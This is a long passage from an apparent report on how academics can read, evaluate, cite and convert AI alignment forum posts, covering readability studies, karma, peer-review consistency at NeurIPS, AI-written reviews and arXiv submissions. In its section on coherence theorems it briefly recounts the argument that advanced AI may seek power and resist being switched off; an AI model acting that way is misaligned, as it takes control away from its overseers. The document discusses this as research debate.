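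Readers complain that some claims aren't precise enough, and this seems the hardest complaint to fix with a glossary or a few references. One commenter had shown forum articles to people working in machine learning. Some replied that the argument had too little connection to mathematics or code for them to judge it. They couldn't say it was wrong, because they weren't sure what it meant. They felt that making it useful would take a lot of work, and saw no reason to do that work for the author.

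Byrnes disagreed that blog posts are generally harder to read than papers. Many machine learning papers come with a blog post, which the researchers write because more people will be able to follow it. Byrnes thought that researchers should write technical pieces for people who already know the subject and accessible pieces for everyone else, and that blogs are good for both. Climate modellers, for example, should spend most of their time working with each other in their own jargon, while some people explain the results to the public.

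Another researcher, who writes both papers and posts, replied that many forum posts aren't clear enough even for insiders. If authors wrote them more carefully, they would need much less extra work to turn them into something academics could use. The researcher also thought forum authors could easily believe they were making progress when a reviewer would quickly have found the work incomplete or already done.

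On LessWrong, posts for specialists and posts for beginners have the same layout and appear in the same list. A journal's name gives academics some idea of the intended audience, but a post's karma doesn't. A newcomer can easily start with a post written for specialists and conclude that the whole field is impenetrable. Byrnes is right that authors can define their terms in a blog post, and they could also prevent much of this confusion by stating at the top whom the post is for and what background it assumes.

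Academic prose can frustrate forum readers in turn. Someone shared a paper on LessWrong, along with its abstract and introduction, that studied the AI safety community from a social science perspective. One reader found the opening fairly hard to read, partly because of its large blocks of text. As far as the reader could tell, it also described what the researchers had done but didn't give the main conclusion.

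### Whether papers are any easier

Researchers have measured the difficulty of academic prose on a large scale, often with the Flesch Reading Ease score. It depends on two averages:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. A passage with 25 words per sentence and two syllables per word scores about 12. Cutting the average word to 1.8 syllables would add 17 points. College graduates should be able to understand text that scores between 0 and 30, though the levels are approximate.

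Plavén-Sigray, Matheson and colleagues (2017), in *The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time*, applied this formula and another to 709,577 abstracts from 123 journals, mostly in biology and medicine. The share of abstracts scoring below zero rose from 14% in 1960 to 22% in 2015. Only two of the journals had clearly become easier to read. Full articles were easier to read than their abstracts, but harder abstracts tended to belong to harder articles.

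Growing specialisation doesn't fully explain the trend. The researchers also found an increase in general scientific jargon, words such as "furthermore" and "novel" that scientists in every field use and other people rarely do. Poor readability affects specialists as well as the public. In an earlier experiment they cite, academics understood scientific abstracts better when these were rewritten to be more readable.

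Machine learning papers are even harder to read. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026) reports that the average readability score of NeurIPS abstracts fell from about 24 in 1987 to 13 in 2024. Other research on arXiv also became harder to read, but more slowly.

The decline has accelerated recently. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) found that the readability of computer science papers fell by more than 25% between 2020 and 2024, compared with an average of 18% across all fields. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, compared preprint abstracts from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Abstracts in AI changed the most. The reading level they required began rising faster, by about an extra half a school year each year. Longer words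 accounted for about four fifths of that change, while sentences became less nested.

The timing suggests that AI writing tools contributed, but these studies can't confirm it. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that papers at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, scored 18.68 by 2026. CHI had also removed its page limits in 2021, and papers grew longer, so either change could be responsible. More authors also strung nouns together, as in "user interface adaptation" instead of "adaptation of the user interface".

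Acronyms make papers harder to read, much as private vocabulary does on the forums. In *The growth of acronyms in the scientific literature*, Barnett and Doubleday (2020) found more than 1.1 million different acronyms in 24 million titles and 18 million abstracts, mostly from health and medicine. About 79% appeared fewer than ten times, so a reader who learned one would probably never need it again. Rangarajan and Krishnan found that the share was about 89% at NeurIPS, where acronyms per 100 title words rose from 0.33 in 1987 to 3.21 in 2024.

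None of these studies scored forum posts, so they don't show whether posts or papers are easier to read. Posts might score well on the Flesch formula, because many are conversational, but the formula measures only the length of words and sentences. "Sharp left turn" would score as very easy, but an academic could know all three words without knowing that, on the forums, the phrase refers to a scenario in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas and its good behaviour does not.

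In *Words as Gatekeepers*, Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022) looked for both words that only specialists use and ordinary words with special meanings in a discipline. Across hundreds of subfields, papers with more jargon sometimes got more citations and sometimes fewer, depending on the field, but more jargon almost always went with less influence on other disciplines. This is a correlation in academic papers. If it also holds for posts, forum vocabulary may do little harm among regulars but still put off a philosopher or an economist.

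Academics don't have a strong incentive to write more clearly, either. In Rangarajan and Krishnan's data, abstracts from the most cited tenth of NeurIPS papers scored only 2.1 points higher than those from the least cited tenth. *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* tested common advice about abstracts in several disciplines and found that brevity and clarity often went with fewer citations.

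### Reading with an AI assistant

Many academics now have AI to help them with difficult texts. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, nearly half of whom used AI every day. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Reading and learning accounted for 28% of the average scientist's research messages, the largest share of any activity, according to a Chinese news report on the study (智东西, *科学家拿AI干什么？*, 2026). OpenAI employed or paid all three authors, and the scientists had signed up to use its product. The scientists' fields included computer science and mathematics but not philosophy, economics or psychology.

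Small interview studies suggest that AI assistants are most useful to people reading outside their speciality, such as academics new to alignment. The six graduate researchers interviewed for *TreeReader* (2025) found AI summaries useful mainly for papers outside their core field, because summaries on familiar topics were too wordy. The drug-development specialists in *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) used AI to get a first overview of a topic and to summarise papers, and several checked the output against the originals. One had stopped using it to find literature after it invented too many sources.

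There seems to be no comparable study of academics reading forum posts, but the benefits probably carry over. An assistant can explain "instrumental convergence" in a sentence, summarise a long sequence, and suggest what a decision theorist would call the same idea. It can also open a forum post directly, while a reader may have to upload a paywalled article. Vocabulary, length and missing references should therefore be less of an obstacle than in 2022. Academics might also be more willing to try a post from an unknown author, since a summary takes a minute to read.

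An AI assistant is less help when a claim is vague. If an academic asks for a mathematical version, the assistant may produce one that is clear and plausible but isn't what the author meant, and a newcomer would struggle to notice. To check it, they have to read the post and the earlier posts it relies on, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save. 智东西 reported that nearly half of the 251 scientists who answered OpenAI's survey said having to check AI output limited its value.

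Senior researchers also use these tools less. 冯 (2026) reports, in *青年科学家引领“AI先行”科研发现*, on a survey with more than 10,400 responses. About 48% of early-career researchers often used AI to gather information or to improve and edit papers, compared with about 34% of more senior ones. A doctoral student may therefore find an unfamiliar sequence of posts easier to get through than their supervisor would.

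## Judging whether a post is right

Academics who understand a post still have to decide whether to believe it. In their own discipline, they can check the argument themselves and often know the author's reputation. In a new field, they rely more on other people's judgment, and forums and academic venues provide different evidence of that judgment.

| Signal | What it tells a newcomer | How it can mislead |
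|---|---|---|
| Author of a post | Their record, if the reader can find it | A pseudonym could belong to an expert or a beginner |
| Karma | How much the site's voters liked the post | Technical posts may get few votes, however good they are |
| Comments | Which objections readers raised and how the author answered | Silence may mean that nobody checked |
| LessWrong's yearly review | Which posts voters still valued long after publication | Voters may care more about influence than accuracy |
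| Journal or conference | That an editor or committee accepted the paper | A different committee might have rejected it |
| Published reviews | What the reviewers doubted | Reviewers miss errors, and some leave the work to AI |

### What karma and the yearly review measure

Regular users' votes count the most, so high karma mainly means that those users liked a post. They may have liked it because it was right, because it was timely, or because they admire the author.

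Low karma is even harder to interpret. A doctoral student in AI safety at Oxford published a theorem at a leading AI theory conference, giving conditions under which an agent at least as intelligent as a human would not try to kill everyone. The student's Alignment Forum post about it got 22 upvotes and one comment. Readers may have thought the result unimportant, or few of them may have worked through the proof. When the student complained about the lack of interest, a commenter disputed the student's account of the work in the most popular reply, and the student said the reply contained obvious errors. An outsider would have to read the paper to find out who was right.

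LessWrong's yearly review is a more considered judgment. Users vote on which older posts deserve attention, write public reviews of those posts, and then hold a final vote. In *Review AI Alignment posts*, a member of the site's staff suggested using the review of posts from 2021 to test how a proper alignment review might work. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts. The staff had been reluctant to set up anything more official because alignment researchers don't yet agree on what good work looks like.

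Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, often found alignment writing confused or short on argument, but he doubted that this review would help. He expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about which research was worth doing, but he wanted someone to check the details. Forum commenters weren't very good at that, and most didn't know enough machine learning to judge a technical paper. In Shah's experience, academic reviewers spend most of their effort on the details.

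A LessWrong staff member replied that critics like Shah could write good reviews. Shah already gave authors detailed feedback, mostly on papers and in private. Publishing it would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for readers with different backgrounds. The staff member also said that experts sometimes check a post in a private document before it is published. Newcomers may therefore never see the most useful review, even on a forum.

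### The case for expert reviewers

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2023 that effective altruists should put much more of their work through peer review, and the argument also applies to alignment posts. A journal editor chooses reviewers who have a record in the subject. The reviewers are anonymous, so they can be blunt without risking a friendship or a grant, and the editor can refuse to publish until the author has dealt with their objections. On a forum, anyone can comment, usually after publication, and the author can ignore the comments.

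Thorstad supports this with a survey by Mark Ware, in which 93% of researchers disagreed that peer review is unnecessary and 89% said it had improved their own last paper. Thorstad also cites two studies of whether reviewers can recognise promising work. Li and Agha (2015) found that, among projects the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2008, those with better review scores led to more publications and citations. Card and DellaVigna (2020) found that papers submitted to four leading economics journals later got more citations if the reviewers had recommended them more strongly.

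This is reasonable evidence that specialists can spot work that other specialists will use. It is weaker evidence that they can tell whether the work is correct, because people also cite papers that are wrong. The survey respondents had built their careers in the system they were asked about, and none of these studies compared papers with forum posts. If papers are more reliable, much of the difference may come from the extra work authors do before review. Thorstad spends about four hours on an average blog post and about four months on an average paper.

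The Oxford student also argued that votes and comments can't replace peer review. An argument about an error can end unresolved six replies down, where hardly anyone reads it, while the post stays unchanged. The student didn't accept that ordinary reviewers can't follow alignment arguments, since the student's own paper on how advanced AI could kill everyone had passed review at a venue connected with AAAI.

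The student advised researchers to treat an important unreviewed claim as a reason to investigate, and policymakers to wait for the reviewed version. The advice to researchers seems sensible for an established academic using the forums, but checking claims is a real burden for someone who doesn't yet know the field.

### What insiders know

Regular readers of the forums know which authors to trust, while academics from other fields have to find out.

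Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that taking on people he already knew was much easier, because he had to vet strangers from scratch. An academic reading an unfamiliar author also has to start from scratch, and has no colleagues in the field to ask.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the field produces and spreads its ideas. They argue that several overlapping movements have merged into one community, which sustains itself through forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Someone can therefore discover an idea, find a job working on it and publish the result through the same networks.

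If they are right, broad agreement on a forum is weaker evidence than it looks, since many of the people agreeing may have learned the subject from one another. This doesn't make their shared view wrong, and other specialities are also small and close-knit. But a newcomer can't easily tell whether the people who agree reached their opinions independently.

Shared funding also makes comments harder to judge. A commenter may depend on the same funder as the author they are defending, and nothing beside the comment would show it. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups working on advanced AI, according to Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving.

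### Objections in public

Forum readers can at least see the arguments. An academic who had spent 23 years in cognitive psychology and neuroscience thought the Alignment Forum solved a problem with journals, where researchers who criticise a popular theory annoy its supporters and may struggle to get the criticism published. On the forum, they thought, a good objection appears immediately and earns its author visible credit. They thought this worked only in a closed community of experts like the Alignment Forum, and not on LessWrong.

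One author replied to Thorstad by comparing the journal reviews of their own paper with the comments on LessWrong. Neither set was better in every way, but only commenters on LessWrong and Twitter raised what turned out to be the strongest objection, that the measured growth was faster than exponential. This is one case, and the author was judging their own critics, but it shows that expert reviewers can miss something a larger crowd notices.

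With most journals, readers learn that a paper passed review, but not whether a reviewer had doubts about the central claim. Machine learning conferences are more open. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, and ICLR's reviews are public too, so a newcomer can look up what the reviewers thought. But these reviews are written for the authors and the committee, and can be hard for anyone else to follow. The planned alignment journal would also ask reviewers to write short assessments for readers.

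Posts also receive uneven scrutiny in public debate. The journal's planners complain that experts mostly scrutinise popular posts, and the single comment on the Oxford student's theorem is consistent with this. A post with eighty comments may have been examined better than most journal articles, while a post with two has probably not been examined at all. Nobody is responsible for finding commenters with the right background, one of whom might also have noticed that a new interpretability method already existed under another name.

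### When two committees review the same paper

Academics who trust peer review more than comments would benefit from knowing how often reviewers disagree. NeurIPS has twice measured this by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs repeated it on a larger scale and report the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

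| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About 50% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The random figures depend on the acceptance rate, and in 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of these papers on average. If both had picked that share by lottery, they would have disagreed on about 35% of the papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The real committees disagreed less often, but a second committee would still have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted.

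The 23% may slightly understate the disagreement, because 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews automatically count as agreement. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

Acceptance at NeurIPS is still informative. In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had about a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first rejected. A newcomer should give acceptance some weight, but shouldn't dismiss a preprint because NeurIPS rejected it.

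Cortes and Lawrence also looked at where the disagreement came from. They split each score into three parts:

score = quality of the paper + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's personal opinion of the paper

After correcting for leniency, about half of the variation in scores came from quality, meaning whatever the reviewers agreed on, and about half came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share (variances of 1.28 and 1.27). Seven years later, accepted papers with higher scores had no more citations than those with lower scores, but among the rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying good ones.

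Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers about the 203 papers that had split the committees, and got feedback on 99. In 48% of the answers, the senior reviewer said the paper was borderline. More worryingly, in some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. Only 7% of the answers conceded that the other committee had been right.

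More recent evidence suggests that little has changed. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public scores for 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 to simulate a second committee's decisions. The estimated disagreement was 20–25%, with no clear trend, although submissions grew about 24-fold. The true figure may be higher, because the method underestimated the NeurIPS result, giving 21.9% instead of 26.6%.

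These are all machine learning conferences, where thousands of busy people review papers to a deadline. A philosopher or economist may be used to journals that work more slowly and ask for several rounds of revision, and the NeurIPS figures don't show how reliable those journals' reviews are.

### When reviewers use AI

A conference's name on a paper should mean that experts have examined it. Readers can be less sure of this now than in 2021. The AI-detection company Pangram estimated that AI wrote about 21% of ICLR's 2026 reviews in full, according to *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026).

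Some use of AI in peer review is official policy. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that ICLR let reviewers use language models to write reviews in 2026, and that AAAI supplied AI reviews alongside human ones. It cites a survey in which 56% of ICLR's 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews.

The best evidence on how language models affect peer review comes from ICML, which received 24,661 papers in 2026. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. The first banned language models entirely. The second allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to judge the work. The policy made almost no difference to scores, and the committees accepted about 27% of papers under each.

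That doesn't show that AI reviews are as good as human ones, because the looser policy still required reviewers to form their own opinions, and many reviewers broke the rules. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted at least one forbidden use. Detection software classed only 52% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37% under the looser policy.

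The software's figures are rough. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that detectors often mistake a human review for an AI one if the reviewer used AI to polish it. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) makes the related point that sorting reviews into "human" and "AI" is too simple, because many combine a human judgment with AI wording.

Using AI doesn't necessarily make a review worse. Kim and colleagues also describe an earlier test at a major machine learning conference, in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the organisers had deliberately inserted. GPT-4, released in 2023, could find certain flaws. An academic choosing between a reviewed paper and a well-argued post can't assume somebody has checked the paper's proofs.

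### The argument about coherence theorems

The long comment thread on *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) shows what an academic can get from public debate. The post challenged an argument that AI safety researchers had been discussing for about fifteen years. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who posts as EJT, wrote it during a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and thanked someone called Dan for help getting it onto the Alignment Forum. Thornley's LessWrong profile later listed a research position at Oxford.

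The argument concerns agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent gives every outcome a number and chooses the action with the highest average, weighted by probability. A strategy is "dominated" if some other strategy is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument goes:

1. Theorems prove that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it behaves as if it maximises expected utility.
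2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will behave as if it maximises expected utility.

Many authors go on to argue that such an AI would probably seek power and resist being switched off. Others had questioned the conclusion before Thornley wrote. Shah, for example, had raised objections that Grace (2021) answered in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Thornley instead attacked the first step, after looking up the theorems people cited for it and finding that none of them proves it.

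The best known is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four conditions. One condition is completeness, which requires that for any two options, the agent likes one at least as much as the other. The theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes completeness.

Thornley gives an example of an agent that lacks completeness, a condition that may sound trivial. The agent has to choose between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference with the extra dollar, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

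The usual objection is that someone could exploit this agent. Suppose it can take the egg plus a dollar, or move on to a second choice between the album and the egg alone. It might move on, since it doesn't prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. It might then take the egg, since it doesn't prefer the album to the egg. It would end up a dollar worse off than if it had taken the first option.

Thornley answers that the agent can follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If it had passed up the egg plus a dollar, it would take the album. The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as those preferences are consistent in other ways and the agent knows which choices are coming.

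#### What the comments add

Several commenters disliked the title, saying the theorems were real and clearly had something to do with coherence. One compared the post to announcing that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions don't always hold. Thornley replied that the post used the term as earlier authors had, and that on a looser definition the theorems exist but don't support the conclusion.

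Another objection was that Thornley was attacking a strong claim that nobody believed. Thornley apologised for not making it clearer that the target was a weaker claim, that any agent who doesn't fit expected utility theory will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. Someone who read only the post could easily miss this.

Charlie Steiner raised a harder problem. An agent that remembers what it turned down, and chooses accordingly, may look from the outside as if it has complete preferences. Thornley called these "great points" and was still working out a view on them. Another commenter, Lucius, later took up Steiner's objection and argued that decision theory is only about behaviour, so what happens inside the agent is irrelevant.

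Thornley answered with the example of an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting what it wants if it cares about the sequence of trades. We therefore have to say what its preferences are about before we can predict what it will do. Once we have, we can observe gaps in those preferences without looking inside the agent.

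A philosopher arriving now would learn which objections Thornley had already answered, and could follow links to later posts that build on the dispute, including Thornley's 2024 proposal to use incomplete preferences to design AI that doesn't resist being switched off. The post also cites philosophical work, including Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book on money-pump arguments, so a decision theorist would find the material familiar.

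Nobody settled the dispute, though. Thornley seems right that the cited theorems don't prove the first step as stated. Advanced AI might still develop complete preferences, perhaps because remembering rejected options takes resources or because rivals would exploit any gaps. The EA Forum copy's score of 108 doesn't help determine whether it would. A journal reviewer might not have settled that question either, but would probably have made Thornley add the clarification to the text, where later readers would find it.

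### Signals that authors could add

Authors could make their work easier to judge by saying how they checked it and how confident they are. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight principles for this, including independent verification, full reporting of failures and a clear statement of what remains uncertain. Readers would score a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each principle, depending on what they could verify from the text and any code or data.

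The requirements would rise with the stakes:

| Type of claim | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Exploratory idea | Label conjectures, list uncertainties, disclose conflicts of interest |
| Research finding | Plan the analysis in advance, report negative results, provide what others need to repeat the work |
| Claim that a method makes AI safer | Get an independent replication or hostile test, and publish a report on attempts to break the result |
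| Claim used to justify releasing a system | Meet all eight principles, except where publishing details would be dangerous |

Independent verification would be the most useful addition for newcomers, because neither karma nor conference acceptance shows that anyone has repeated the work. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication or outside test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. Ten papers are too few to give a precise figure for the field, and only Navaie assessed them.

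The requirements for exploratory ideas would suit forum posts and take little effort to meet. Some authors already meet some of them. Grace's post opens with a note that it gives a current view and that Grace hadn't read everything on the topic, which an outsider couldn't learn from a karma score.

Meeting the stricter requirements would be expensive, since somebody has to carry out the replication and pay for it. Authors could also fill in the forms without doing better work, so Navaie proposes random checks and a public channel for corrections. In a trial on eight papers, people applying the scoring system mostly agreed with one another, but the trial didn't test whether papers with higher scores were more likely to be right.

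## Citing posts and turning them into papers

Academics who want to build on a post in a paper of their own have to cite it. Nothing forbids this. The common style guides have a format for blog posts, and some machine learning papers link to LessWrong. But a post supplies only some of what editors, reviewers and later readers expect from a citation.

### What a citation has to supply

| What the citing author needs | Forum post | arXiv preprint |
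|---|---|---|
| A text that stays the same | The author can edit it at any time | Each revision gets a new number, and the old versions stay online |
| A date | Yes, though a reader may not notice later edits | Yes, for every version |
| An author | Sometimes only a pseudonym | Named authors, usually with an affiliation |
| A permanent copy | Lasts as long as the site does | arXiv rarely removes papers and has arranged for two outside services to preserve them |
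| A record that reviewers accept | Depends on the reviewer | More often, but not always |

Editing a post can make earlier criticism of it look mistaken. For example, Thornley clarified in the comments which claim his post on coherence theorems argued against. If a decision theorist published a paper criticising the post and Thornley later moved that clarification into the post, the criticism would seem to miss the point, and readers couldn't easily tell why. Authors can guard against this in a few minutes per citation by linking to the exact comment, giving the date they read it and saving a copy in a web archive.

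Authors can't do much about a reviewer who objects to posts in general. Zhou and colleagues, summarising earlier research, describe preprints as dated, permanent records that scholars can list when they apply for jobs, promotion or grants. But they also report surveys in which many researchers hesitated to cite preprints or count them in evaluations. Reviewers who doubt preprints will presumably doubt pseudonymous posts more, though nobody seems to have surveyed them about this.

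### What literature reviews leave out

Many academics learn about a new subject through a literature review. Reviewers who search databases systematically won't find forum posts, because the databases don't contain any.

For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched Web of Science and Scopus, another subscription database, on 1 November 2023. They found 2,666 papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". To catch important work that hadn't been through peer review, they also followed citation links from 11 influential papers, which added 117. After screening, they kept 383.

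They argue from these papers that AI safety is much broader than worry about human extinction, and that much of it continues ordinary safety engineering. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail when someone slightly corrupts their input.

The review is good evidence that a large peer-reviewed literature on practical safety problems exists, and that academics can contribute to it without holding any view about extinction. It can't show how common each concern is in the field as a whole, because a search for "robust" will find many papers on robustness, and a search of journals and conferences will miss arguments that people make mainly on forums. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge the second problem, calling LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum central platforms for some communities and saying that a truly comprehensive study would analyse them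 in detail.

A larger count from November 2026 has similar limits. *Whose Safety?*, which is mainly about how little safety research deals with racial harm, used a language model to sort the 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. It classed 2,182 as safety research, and the yearly number rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Of the 2,182, 72% were about interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 37 were about agent foundations. Control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risks together accounted for another 28, or 1.3%.

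These figures cover only papers accepted to the conferences' main programmes. They leave out workshops, journals, preprints, company reports and posts, so they don't measure how much alignment research exists or what most of it is about. Someone who read only the 1.3% figure could conclude that hardly anybody studies scheming, when much of that work may be elsewhere. The classification is also uncertain for borderline papers. A second language model often gave a different label for whether safety was a main aim of a paper, although a human checker agreed with the original model's label in 29 of 34 disputed cases.

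The two numbers aren't comparable either, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh counted work on making ordinary classifiers robust, while *Whose Safety?* put most of it in a separate category. An academic trying to gauge the field's size will get a different answer from each, and neither count includes forum posts. Arb Research's annual review does include them, but its team had to search the forums separately.

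Reviews written for governments and companies can have the same gap. A former research consultant who prepared evidence summaries for both said that work missing from Google Scholar and the research repositories almost always got left out.

### The 2022 proposal to use arXiv

In 2022, an alignment researcher argued on the Alignment Forum that many posts could easily be on arXiv too. Google Scholar would then list them, and people who follow arXiv's newsletters would see them. Others could also count their citations, and a paper with some citations tends to attract more readers and more citations. Machine learning papers or Wikipedia articles could also cite a preprint more credibly than a post.

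The researcher also worried, though more tentatively, that somebody else could publish an idea from a post and get the credit. A post has a date too, but Zhou and colleagues report that researchers in many disciplines accept a preprint's date stamp as proof of who came first.

One commenter added that some authors want people from other backgrounds to take their work at face value, without first having to form an opinion of LessWrong. An arXiv link lets them share the work without advertising a connection to the forum.

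The proposal's author thought most LessWrong posts should stay where they were, and that arXiv made sense for research whose audience was wider than the site's readers. A preprint also wouldn't solve the problem with literature reviews, because both of the counts above leave out most preprints. A converted post would usually have to pass peer review as well before a similar study included it.

### Converting a post, step by step

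According to the proposal, a post that already looked like a paper might only need to be converted to a PDF, which might take less than an hour. People who had tried it reported very different experiences.

A commenter, Dan H, advised against submitting a post to arXiv if it had taken less than about 300 hours. arXiv's moderators had told some professors that they would probably reject work at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project. The 300-hour threshold seems stricter than what arXiv requires in practice. David Manheim, who writes for both forums and academic venues, had three papers on arXiv that grew out of forum work, and at least one of the original posts had taken far less time than that. He also had a fourth paper there that should not have been posted, because it was poorly researched and already superseded by other people's work. Authors evidently can't rely on the moderators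 to tell them whether a post is new.

Someone writing a forum post can assume that readers know the previous discussion, but in a paper they have to explain it and relate the result to academic work. This often changes the content. One of Manheim's papers began as a post by Scott Garrabrant about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. Manheim disagreed with parts of the post, and the paper also covers those disagreements.

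**Formatting.** Computer scientists and mathematicians usually write papers in LaTeX, a typesetting system, and arXiv prefers to receive the LaTeX files. Dan H recommended the standard layout of a big machine learning conference. One author had no trouble with a Word document designed to look like LaTeX. A LessWrong team member nearly finished a feature that turned posts into academic-looking PDFs, but shelved it after running into a problem.

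**Choosing a section and finding an endorser.** arXiv divides computer science into sections. Dan H suggested "Computers and Society" for conceptual or philosophical work, and the sections on machine learning, vision or language for technical work. A mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv advised against listing a paper in too many sections, because each section's moderators then get to look at it. First-time authors may also need an endorsement from someone who already publishes there.

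**Passing moderation.** arXiv's moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in the subject. They check that a submission is original research, has proper sections and references, keeps a fairly neutral tone and would interest the discipline. They don't give authors feedback. The mathematician had never been delayed and usually needed less than 15 minutes to submit a paper. Another commenter said arXiv took weeks, explained nothing and was hostile to independent researchers without a PhD. Manheim had submitted work without an affiliation and hadn't found that.

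#### What the conversions cost

The best record of how long it takes to turn a post into a paper comes from a paper about why people work on agent foundations. Issa Rice spent perhaps less than 20 hours writing the original post, although most of the reading and thinking had happened during an earlier project. Rice then logged 89 hours turning it into a paper. Manheim estimated spending another 20 to 60 hours, and put the total at close to 150.

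Manheim thought much of this time had improved the work, especially the time spent on extra writing, figures and citations. He didn't think the work had improved from making the style more scholarly or struggling with margins and diagrams in LaTeX.

| Work | Reported cost of conversion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant and Manheim on Goodhart's law | About 100 hours, shared among several people | On arXiv; 7 citations in the first year and 50 more by the time Manheim reported |
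| Rice and Manheim on agent foundations | 89 logged hours, about 150 in all | On arXiv; no citations yet in Google's index when Manheim reported |
| Report from a project modelling the risks of advanced AI | A few dozen hours and a couple of thousand dollars for editing | On arXiv; no citations yet in Google's index when Manheim reported |
| Neel Nanda on grokking | About $200 for LaTeX formatting | arXiv rejected it twice |
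| Steven Byrnes's series on brain-like AI | Payment to someone for the conversion work | arXiv rejected it, so Byrnes used another repository |

The project report took little work to convert into a paper only because its authors had already put at least a thousand hours into the project. They pasted in screenshots of their diagrams and didn't use LaTeX, and arXiv still accepted the paper.

Five cases are too few to show how often arXiv accepts converted posts, and people are more likely to mention a surprising result than a routine one. The citations for the Goodhart paper are encouraging, but some of them might have gone to Garrabrant's post if the paper hadn't existed.

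#### The two rejections

Nanda's post was about grokking, in which a neural network first memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns the general rule. Nanda had worked out how a small network did this for a type of arithmetic. The first submission to arXiv was the web page printed to a PDF, and arXiv replied that it didn't accept blog posts.

arXiv also rejected the LaTeX version, without giving a reason, although formatting had seemed the obvious explanation for the first rejection. Dan H had said that Tom Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, apparently thought well of the content, and another researcher had pointed out that the post already had an introduction and a list of contributions, like a normal paper. Nanda gave up for the time being and took the experience as evidence that converting a post into a paper isn't easy.

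Nanda and four co-authors, including the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, eventually developed the work into a full paper, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. It appeared on arXiv in January 2023, and ICLR accepted it the same year. So an important result in interpretability was available as a post months before academics could cite it as a paper, and getting it onto arXiv took much more than reformatting.

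Byrnes's text, an introduction to the safety of brain-like AI, was less conventional. It crossed several disciplines and had a casual tone, some funny pictures and little mathematics. It was in a single column and didn't use LaTeX. arXiv rejected it without giving a reason. Byrnes put it on OSF, a multidisciplinary repository, and was satisfied with that. Posting there gives readers a fixed document to cite, but probably brings in fewer machine learning researchers than arXiv would, since they don't check OSF every day.

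After these reports, people argued about whether the original proposal had been misleading. One LessWrong user concluded that arXiv's moderators didn't want forum posts at all. The proposal's author objected that it had warned about formatting and that some posts already look like papers. Another researcher said they had seen papers on arXiv that clearly came from the alignment community and weren't especially well presented. arXiv does accept work that began on the forums, but authors can't count on it.

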